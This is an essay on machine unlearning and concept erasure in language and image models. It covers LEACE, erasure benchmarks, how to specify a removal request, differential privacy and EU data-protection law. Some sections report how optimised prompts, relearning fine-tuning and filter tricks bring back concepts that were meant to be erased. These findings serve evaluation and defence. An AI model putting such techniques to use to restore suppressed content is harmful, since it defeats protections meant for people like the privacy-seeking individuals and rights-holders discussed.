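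The openly licensed pictures lacked the captions needed for training, so the developers generated synthetic ones. The captioning system may have added the name "Mickey Mouse" to photographs whose owners never wrote it. If so, the link between the name and the character came partly from the captioning system's own training data, which the licence check didn't cover.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) reports a similar test that produced pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants. The paper describes these images as absent from the training data, but the same figure seems to include a picture from the dataset, so the test probably only repeats the Mickey Mouse result. A stricter test would delete those photographs too, retrain the model, and ask for the character by name and by description. The model would probably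 fail when given only the name, but it might well draw a mouse with round black ears, white gloves and red shorts if asked for one.

### Defining a concept by labelled examples

Researchers can define a concept with labelled examples and erase it from a model's internal representations, without finding every document that contributes to it. For instance, someone labels a set of biographies as being about women or men, and "gender" then means whatever distinguishes the vectors that the model produces for the two groups. The labels settle where the concept's boundary lies, at least for the experiment.

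Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give an exact guarantee for one kind of erasure. Let $x$ be a vector from the model and $z$ its label. A *linear classifier* predicts the label by multiplying each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The concept counts as erased if the best linear classifier does no better than a constant guess, which ignores the vector:

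$$\min_{V,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(Vx + b,\; z)\big] \;=\; \min_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b,\; z)\big]$$

Here $V$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss. The equation has to hold for every convex loss, a class that includes the losses people normally use to train linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a much simpler condition, that every group has the same average vector:

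$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z = i] = \mathbb{E}[x] \quad \text{for every label } i$$

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, the classifier gives both groups the same average score. With a convex loss, varying individual scores around that average can't reduce the average loss.

Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least:

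$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\, (x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

The formula first subtracts the average vector from $x$. The matrix $W$ then rescales the difference so that its components are uncorrelated and equally spread out, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The result is the part of $x$ that a linear classifier could use, and LEACE subtracts it from $x$.

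Belrose and colleagues tried this on biographies represented by BERT, an older Google language model. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier also became fairer. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified a given profession for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

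But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. LEACE had made the average vector of all women equal to that of all men, but the gap compares women and men within each profession, where the averages can still differ.

The researchers also erased a much more basic concept, the part of speech, from every layer of several language models. Before the erasure, LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text, where a lower figure means better prediction. Erasing an equally large random part of its vectors made no difference, but erasing the parts of speech raised the figure to 1.73. A model that depends on a concept for nearly everything it writes can't lose it without becoming much worse at predicting text, and the same would presumably be true of "person".

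### Getting round the guarantee

Two groups can have the same average vector and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each biography has a vector of two numbers. For women the vector is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), for men it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and within each group both are equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so gender already counts as erased and LEACE would change nothing. Yet the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a neural network can learn to compute it, though a linear classifier can't.

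This happens with real representations too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier erasure methods, including some designed to resist nonlinear classifiers. Even after the most thorough of these, a nonlinear classifier could predict race or gender with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely open. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general solution can leave the rest of the information intact, since in the worst case a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

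A model can also infer a concept from correlated features after explicit mentions of it are removed. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, describe a recruiting model that favoured men because most of its training data came from men. Removing explicit mentions of gender didn't solve the problem, because the data still included clues such as the names of all-women colleges. Similarly, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that a concept can be nearly undetectable by a linear classifier across a whole dataset but detectable within each category of the task.

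When a concept correlates with information that people want to keep, it is impossible to remove the concept completely and keep all of that information. For example, if most nurses in the data are women, knowing that someone is a nurse is evidence about their gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) treats each vector as a combination of the concept and everything else, and its guarantee explicitly assumes that the two are statistically independent.

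Their method trains one network to compress each vector and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the gender label. Because the second network receives the label separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the compressed version and the label. With BERT, this reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, while profession could still be predicted with 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method allowed 61% accuracy on profession at best.

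The amount of accuracy lost through erasure depends on both the data and the model. Akbari and colleagues made their data more skewed, so that 80% of the happy posts were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The more they skewed it, the more erasing race damaged the model's ability to tell happy posts from sad ones. With vectors from a more capable DeepSeek model, however, they could erase gender from the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. They take this as a sign that the loss comes from how a model has organised what it learned, and not necessarily from a real-world link between the attributes. This can only be partly right, because a representation that identified every nurse would still contain some information about gender.

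### Erasing concepts from image generators

Methods for removing concepts from image generators usually start from a word instead of a set of labels. They adjust the generator so that a prompt containing "car", for example, no longer produces a car. Many do this by changing the layers that connect the words in a prompt to parts of the picture.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, using 5,056 prompts that combined 79 kinds of object with sizes, colours and materials. Four pictures were generated for each prompt. Before erasure, about 92% of the pictures contained the requested object. Afterwards, this fell to 23–35% for objects meant to be erased, but it also fell to 53–68% for objects meant to be kept.

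The erasures were both too narrow and too broad. Erasing "car" could leave "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" could damage "red bus". When Saha and colleagues erased a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for members of the category still worked in more than 80% of cases across six categories. After "couch" was erased, a generator sometimes gave the couch's colour to another object, so a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant might produce a blue plant. Erasing the members of a category one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once, but someone has to list them first.

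Artistic styles show the same trade-off. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) introduces a method called CeFlune and compares it with others at erasing one artist's style. The table gives erasure rates, roughly the share of pictures in which the requested style or object failed to appear:

| Method | Target style | Five other artists' styles | Five unrelated objects |
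|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| UCE | 44% | 13% | 1% |
| ESD | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 27% | 1% |
| CeFlune | 100% | 23% | 3% |
| SAeUron | 100% | 55% | 100% |

SAeUron erased the style by breaking the generator, which also lost all five objects. CeFlune did much better, but still removed other artists' styles in almost a quarter of cases. A separate score for how well pictures in those styles matched their prompts fell from 31.5 to 24.9. CeFlune's success also depended on the generator. Across six concepts, its average erasure rate was 97% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 93% on FLUX, but only 75% on Stable Diffusion XL.

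These tests mostly used ordinary prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) also used prompts optimised to bring an erased concept back. With ordinary prompts, ESD reduced how often the concept appeared from 96% to 27%, but with the optimised prompts the rate was 67%. For UCE, the rate rose from 19% to 37%. For a third method, Receler, it stayed at 15% because Receler's training had included such attacks. Receler may be less robust to kinds of attack its developers didn't anticipate.

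### Erasing concepts from language models

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out four tests for erasing a concept from a language model and applies them to eleven concepts. After erasure, the model should fail questions about the concept but still write coherently and keep its other knowledge, including of similar subjects. It should also resist *relearning*, in which an attacker trains it on related text that doesn't contain the answers. If the model can then answer the questions, it had probably either kept the answers or could work them out from what it had kept.

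Relearning reverses the effect of most methods for removing a concept. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suggest that this is partly because earlier methods don't change the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each word fragment when it first enters the model. Their addition, EMBER, also removes the concept's features from these vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy after relearning returned to 35% with EMBER, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods. The model's writing became less coherent only around a small set of tokens that belong almost exclusively to the concept.

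Question-based tests only measure knowledge of facts about a concept, so a model could fail every question about Cubism and still describe a face in a Cubist way. To test for toxicity, researchers have to examine what the model writes. Simai and colleagues used their method to steer Qwen2.5 7B away from toxic text when completing prompts. At the strongest setting they compared, its average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.018, but its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model, rose from 3.4 to 6.9. The completions also strayed further from their prompts. A milder setting reduced toxicity only to 0.074 but raised perplexity only to 3.8.

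This experiment changed the model's vectors while the model generated text, but not its parameters, so it suppressed toxicity without removing it. The method even requires a network that has learned how toxic and harmless text differ.

### When a working definition is enough

A definition this exact may seem unnecessary. A studio that complains about Spiderman wants a generator to stop drawing pictures that people recognise as Spiderman, and a company can test for that without defining Spiderman exactly.

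Alkhatib and colleagues turn this idea into a definition of unlearning. The developer chooses a grading function, which could be a person or another model, and a threshold that an output has to reach. Let $a = 1$ if an output gives the user what they asked for, and $a = 0$ if it doesn't. The unlearned model must then satisfy

$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}[a = 1] \ge 1 - \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{\text{forget}}[a = 0] \ge \beta$$

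where the first probability covers ordinary requests and the second covers requests for the forbidden concept. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.99$, the generator must satisfy at least 95% of ordinary requests and fail at least 99% of requests for Spiderman. The definition doesn't mention retraining, so nobody has to decide which costumes and comics a retrained model should have seen.

A developer can check such a figure with a sample. Suppose 300 randomly chosen requests for Spiderman produce no recognisable Spiderman. If the true rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Gray and Smith's experts advise choosing a test that fits the purpose. A developer worried about exact copying should test for that, and one worried about personal facts should test whether the model reveals them in any wording.

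The guarantee covers only requests like those in the sample. This limitation matters because *M-ErasureBench* shows that the same edited generator can look safe with ordinary prompts but fail most of the time when attacked with optimised ones. Alkhatib and colleagues accept the limitation but think statistical methods for changing data can reduce it.

A working definition also depends on the quality of its labels or grader. Simai and colleagues point out that the "race" labels in one standard dataset come from the dialect of each post, not from the writer's self-reported race. A method that passes every test on that dataset has removed information about dialect, which may not be what a developer who wanted to remove race intended.

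For Spiderman, someone still has to tell the grader whether a child in a costume counts. Alkhatib and colleagues reply that an explicit grading function at least makes this choice visible, whereas comparison with a retrained model hides it. That seems right, and it helps when people disagree, because the studio and the company can look at the same hundred pictures and see which ones they dispute.

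## Saying what an unlearning method must remove

An explicit grader can define what counts as a picture of Spiderman, but it isn't enough for Carlos's request, because someone could use a model to infer where he will be even if the model never outputs his location. Whether they can depends on how well they reason, what they already know and how sure they need to be.

A complete removal request therefore fixes five things: the target, the reasoner who must not be able to infer it, the auxiliary information that reasoner has, the probability that may remain, and the knowledge that must survive. Let $M$ be the original model and $M'$ the model after unlearning. For a target $t$, a reasoner $R$ with auxiliary information $I$, and a set of questions $Q$ that the model should answer as it did before, the request is

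$$\Pr_R[\,t \mid M', I\,] \le \gamma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{q \sim Q}[\,M'(q) = M(q)\,] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The first condition limits the probability that the reasoner can assign to the target after using the new model. The second requires the new model to give the same answers as the old one to nearly all the questions in $Q$.

Wei and colleagues use a definition of unlearning that already includes a target, a reasoner and a threshold, but not auxiliary information or the knowledge the model must retain. Deep unlearning uses a fixed set of rules instead of a reasoner, and requires that the target can't be derived at all.

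### Carlos's request in full

Suppose Carlos lives alone in Boston and is worried that burglars will find out his flat is empty. An engineer who took the original request literally could delete Susan's city and street but keep the fact that she lives in Pennsylvania. That would hide that Carlos is in Philadelphia, but a burglar could still infer that he is in Pennsylvania and that his flat is empty.

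The target should therefore be that Carlos will be away from home on Thursday. The party implies this whatever city Susan lives in, and the train implies it to anyone who knows that Carlos lives in Boston, so the only minimal removal set is {party, train}. Susan's address can stay. The original target had two minimal removal sets and there was no logical reason to prefer either, but asking Carlos what he was afraid of leads to a target that has only one.

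| Part of the request | What Carlos and the company agree |
|---|---|
| Target | Carlos will be away from home on Thursday |
| Reasoner | Anyone using the company's public chatbot, with written reasoning switched on, who may also pass its answers to a stronger model |
| Auxiliary information | Carlos's name, his address in Boston and the fact that he lives alone |
| Residual probability | At most 35% |
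| Knowledge that must survive | Susan's address, the party and its other guests, and train routes, with at least 99% of answers on these unchanged |

The threshold is as high as 35% because it has to exceed what a burglar could guess without the chatbot. Suppose people who live alone are away on three Thursdays in ten. A burglar who has never used the chatbot would already put the probability that Carlos is away at 30%. No deletion can bring it below that unless the model misleads people about Carlos, so the company can only limit how far its model raises it.

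The last two rows of the table can also conflict. If the model keeps the facts that Susan is having a party on Thursday and that Carlos is an old friend of hers, a burglar might guess that Carlos is 60% likely to go. The company then has to delete the friendship or the date of the party, or ask Carlos to accept a higher threshold. It is better to discover this conflict before anyone changes the model.

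The reasoner in the table can only ask the model questions. If the company publishes the model's parameters, the burglar could also inspect its internal representations or train it further, and the company would have to test against both.

### Family photographs

What a removal request covers often depends on why the person made it. Suppose Carlos asks a company to remove his photographs from an image generator's training data. Bogen and colleagues left open whether such a request covers family photographs and pictures where the person is only in the background.

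If Carlos objects that the company used his pictures without permission, it should look for every picture of him, including those where he is in the background. If he objects that the generator can draw a recognisable likeness of him on request, the captioned family photographs matter a great deal, but the background ones hardly matter because no caption connects a blurred passer-by with his name.

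Deleting a family photograph to remove Carlos also removes his sister, who may be happy to stay in the training data. The company could blur Carlos's face and keep the rest, but a caption such as "Carlos and his sisters at the beach" would still identify him, and a model trained on pictures of several siblings who resemble him might still produce a fair likeness. To find the pictures, the company will probably need face-recognition software and a photograph of Carlos for comparison, so it has to collect more data about him before it can delete any.

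Deletion laws tend to deal with an easier case. Bogen and colleagues point out that these laws usually cover clearly defined data, such as all the data in one user's account.

### Three standards that disagree

Most claims that a model has unlearned something, or never learned it, rely on one of three standards. One is retraining, which guarantees that the listed items have no influence on the model. Another is deep unlearning, or its probabilistic version above, which requires that nobody can infer the target.

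Between them is *differential privacy*, a limit on how much any one person's data can change the result of training. Gray and Smith list it among the precautions that a developer can take during training, before anyone has asked for a deletion. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private at level $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Pr[A(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in E]$$

for every set of models $E$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. Developers of large models normally use a looser version that adds a very small constant to the right-hand side.

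Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so that $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.105, and let $E$ be the set of models that would call Carlos ill. If training without his records produces such a model 40% of the time, training with them must produce one between about 36% and 44% of the time. Someone who sees the model therefore learns very little about what his records contain, or whether the company had them.

If $\varepsilon$ were 0, replacing one person's data would never change the result. Replacing everyone's data, one person at a time, wouldn't change it either, so the model would come out the same whatever it trained on and would be useless. A developer therefore has to allow each person some influence. Retraining without the listed items gives those items no influence, but it doesn't protect people who haven't asked for removal.

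The guarantee also weakens as more people's data contain the same fact. For $k$ people, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If only Susan has written about Carlos coming to the party, the factor at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 1.1, and the model can barely learn the fact. If 20 guests have written about it, the factor is 7.4. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor for 20 guests is almost 500 million, which gives Carlos no protection.

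Three cases show how far apart the standards are. Each model in the table satisfies exactly one of them:

| Model | Listed items have no influence | One person's data changes little | Target can't be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company deletes Carlos's message about the train and retrains in the ordinary way, but the data still include the party | Yes | No | No |
| The company uses differentially private training on everyone's health records, including Carlos's, and the target is his illness | No | Yes | No |
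| An algorithm breaks every route to the target in the existing model, but other traces of Carlos's messages remain | No | No | Yes |

In the first case, the company has fully met a narrow request, but the burglar can still use the chatbot. In the second, the model has learned from thousands of other patients that people with Carlos's three habits usually have the illness. In the third, Carlos is safe from burglars, but the company has not resolved his complaint if he objected to it using his messages at all.

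Retraining and differential privacy both permit inferences drawn from other people's data. Their supporters would say this is intended, since medical research would be impossible otherwise. The third standard forbids such inferences, which may harm other people. Of the 1,000 people with Carlos's habits, 550 are ill. To bring the rate of illness in the remaining records below 10%, the company would have to delete the records of Carlos and 500 others who are ill. The remaining records would be badly misleading, and the model would predict that the next patient with the same habits is unlikely to have the illness.

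Retraining can also mislead in court. A model retrained without an artist's work may still draw much the same picture, because other copies of the work, or pictures based on it, may remain in the data. A company sued by the artist therefore can't use the similarity to prove that it didn't copy, an argument Bogen and colleagues call tempting but incorrect. A different picture from the retrained model wouldn't prove copying either, because two training runs on identical data can produce different outputs.

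### When to suppress instead

If the inference comes from other people's data, suppression is usually the better aim. It doesn't require deleting anyone else's records, and the model can still answer questions about the illness. It is also faster, since a filter could be running the same afternoon. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, which may be too late to prevent the disclosure.

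Suppression is the wrong aim when people object to the company holding or using the data. It is also not enough for material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse. Whether it works also depends on who runs the model, because a company can put a filter around its own chatbot, but anyone who downloads the model's parameters can run the model without it.

A filter aimed at one piece of information has to keep some form of it to recognise what to block. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once tried to stop people from sharing others' intimate pictures by asking the victims to upload them, so that it could identify copies. Storing a mathematical fingerprint instead of the original sometimes helps. But a fingerprint wouldn't hide a phone number for long, because a computer can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers. A fingerprint also wouldn't work for Carlos's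 whereabouts, because the filter has to recognise the fact in any wording.

A targeted filter can also reveal the secret. If the chatbot discusses Carlos's plans for Wednesday and Friday but refuses to discuss Thursday, the burglar can infer the answer. The company can avoid this with a general rule against revealing private individuals' future whereabouts, which it can apply without storing anything about Carlos. However, the chatbot will then refuse some harmless requests, such as one from a guest who wants to share a lift to the party.

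### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, but only if at least one of six grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, have processed them unlawfully, or have relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The right also has five exceptions, including freedom of expression, public health, and research that erasure would seriously impair.

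Organisations find even ordinary erasure difficult. In 2025, 32 regulators who enforce the GDPR collected answers about it from 764 organisations. They rated overall compliance as "average", according to the European Data Protection Board's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Some organisations had responded to erasure requests by anonymising the data instead of deleting it, using techniques that didn't work well.

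The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and this definition doesn't require anyone to have written the information down. The EDPB notes in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that people may be able to obtain personal data from an AI model's parameters or answers, and that these data may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically. So an inference about Carlos can be personal data even if it is wrong. It is much less clear how a company should erase a fact it never recorded, and Bogen and colleagues say it is still under discussion how Article 17 applies to trained models.

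The opinion does answer the related question of when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining them by querying it, must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including outsiders who were never supposed to have access. This includes considering the additional information a person might have, the cost of getting more, and the technology available.

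This comes surprisingly close to the first four parts of Carlos's request. The opinion targets any personal data from training, covers both the reasoner and the auxiliary information, and uses "insignificant" in place of $\gamma$. A company still has to turn that word into a number before it can test anything. The words "every person" matter too, because an unlearning score averaged over hundreds of targets can be excellent while one person remains exposed.

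The test covers only people whose data went into the model. If a company deletes everything about Carlos and retrains, the model can still count as anonymous even though a user can type in his three habits and ask about his health. The GDPR still applies to the personal data the company processes when it runs the model, such as the details in that prompt.

When a developer has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can impose a fine or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. They may take into account that the developer could retrain. The EDPB also lists voluntary measures that can help a developer justify using the data. One is to let people report that a model has memorised their data and show how to reproduce the problem, so that the developer can try out unlearning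 techniques. If Carlos learned of a prompt that reveals his whereabouts, he could submit it.

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as a draft. It accepted comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, whether data is anonymous depends on who is reasoning from it. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, so whoever anonymises data should judge the result from the position of each party for whom it is meant to be anonymous.

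The draft gives the example of a press release that described someone without naming them. The EU's Court of Justice held that judges must consider what an investigative journalist could work out, not only what an average reader could, because press releases are meant for journalists. A public chatbot has an even wider audience. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says the means of identification to consider range from reading a document to running AI inference or combining datasets through a chain of third parties.

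Data pass the draft's test if no relevant party can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer things about the person from it. An inference counts only if it is precise and reliable enough for someone to single the person out and treat them differently. By this standard, inferring that someone has the same 2% chance of illness as everyone else would presumably be harmless, but inferring a 55% chance might well interest an insurer.

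The board adopted the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on the same day, also as a draft. According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the board concedes in them that developers currently cannot easily make a model unlearn what it has learned, although the draft's requirements don't always take this into account.

The definition of personal data has been in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. On 21 October 2026 the member states announced their position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position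 at that point, and negotiations between the institutions couldn't begin until it did, so the existing definition still applied.

### Profiles and search results

California treats inferences used for profiling as personal information. If a data broker ran a model on everyone in Boston and stored a list of empty flats, the rule would cover the broker, and Carlos could exercise his rights over his entry. But if a company's chatbot could infer that Carlos's flat is empty and hasn't yet done so, the company has no entry to delete.

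In a 2019 case on the right to be forgotten, the Court of Justice ruled that Google should remove links from the results that people in the EU see when they search for a person's name, but didn't have to remove them worldwide. Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from storage. They see the ruling as the closest legal precedent for output suppression.

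The ruling is also a fairly complete specification. The reasoner is someone searching for the person's name from a member state. A search that doesn't use the name may still find the page. Google's measures could be imperfect, but they had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" such users from reaching the links.

### Effort or results

Bogen and colleagues want policymakers to take a similar approach to AI models. They doubt that technical unlearning methods will improve much soon, so no developer could comply with a law that required perfect results. They suggest that judges and regulators decide what counts as a reasonable best effort in each field. For example, a company might have to remove specified training data and suppress related information in outputs. If it did both, it would avoid an enormous fine even if the model still sometimes produced something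 similar.

They argue, in part, that these systems are valuable because they are general. They point out that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it also can't do much besides make toast. Nobody has found a way to build a general-purpose computer that does everything except one forbidden thing, and they expect the same to be true of generative models.

A reasonable-effort rule is risky because showing effort is easier than achieving protection. A company could run an unlearning algorithm and file the report, yet leave Carlos's flat as exposed as before. Bogen and colleagues suggest measuring how hard the suppressed information is to extract afterwards, for instance by having testers attack the system. Such a test needs a stated target, attacker and threshold, and specifying these in writing makes the rule much harder to satisfy with paperwork. Gray and Smith's experts add that the result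 will be a percentage, not a yes or no.

One of those experts took a firmer view, arguing that we should care about what a model stores regardless of what it routinely outputs, because users can trick a filter into letting information through. The EDPB leans the same way in its opinion, asking regulators to consider people with direct access to the model as well as those who use it through a chatbot. Thieves may copy the parameters, and a company may later publish them or remove the filter.

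This is a strong argument when the model has memorised a phone number, but it is harder to apply to latent facts. If a model has stored the facts about the party and the fact that Carlos lives in Boston, these are enough to infer that his flat will be empty, but the model may never have made that inference. Whether we describe it as storing the conclusion depends on how much inference we allow the reasoner, so even a rule about storage has to specify a reasoner.

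### Specifications that go out of date

A target that no one could infer last year may be easy to infer now. Mathematics is the clearest example, because the premises stay fixed while the reasoners improve. For more than twenty years, many computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and they based other results on it. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

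The refutation had always followed from the definitions, so on the deduction reading it was latent in any good textbook. Someone who tested the best reasoners of 2025 would have found that none could derive it, and might have concluded that it was safe. The simpler proofs came quickly, which is also worrying because it suggests that once one reasoner has found a conclusion, others can reach it with much less effort.

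Carlos's case differs because even a better reasoner can't deduce where he will be if nothing in the model or the auxiliary information bears on it. Deep unlearning counts every conclusion that the rules allow, however long the derivation, so it still works against better reasoners who use the same rules. It can fail when someone finds a new rule, such as a habit that turns out to predict an illness, or when new auxiliary information appears. A specification that relies on a particular judge, as Wei and colleagues' does, can also fail simply because a better judge comes out.

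The EDPB's opinion calls for regulators to consider technological developments, and its draft guidelines recommend reassessing from time to time whether anonymised data could identify someone. A removal request could also allow for such developments by giving the date of the test, the strongest reasoner used, and the events that should trigger a new test, such as the release of a better model or the leak of a relevant database.

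How long the protection has to last depends on the secret. Carlos's trip stops mattering to a burglar on Friday, but his illness could matter to an insurer for the rest of his life. A company that runs its model on its own servers can retest the model each year and repair it. Once the company publishes the parameters, it can't recall them, so it has to guess in advance what reasoners will be able to do for as long as the secret matters.
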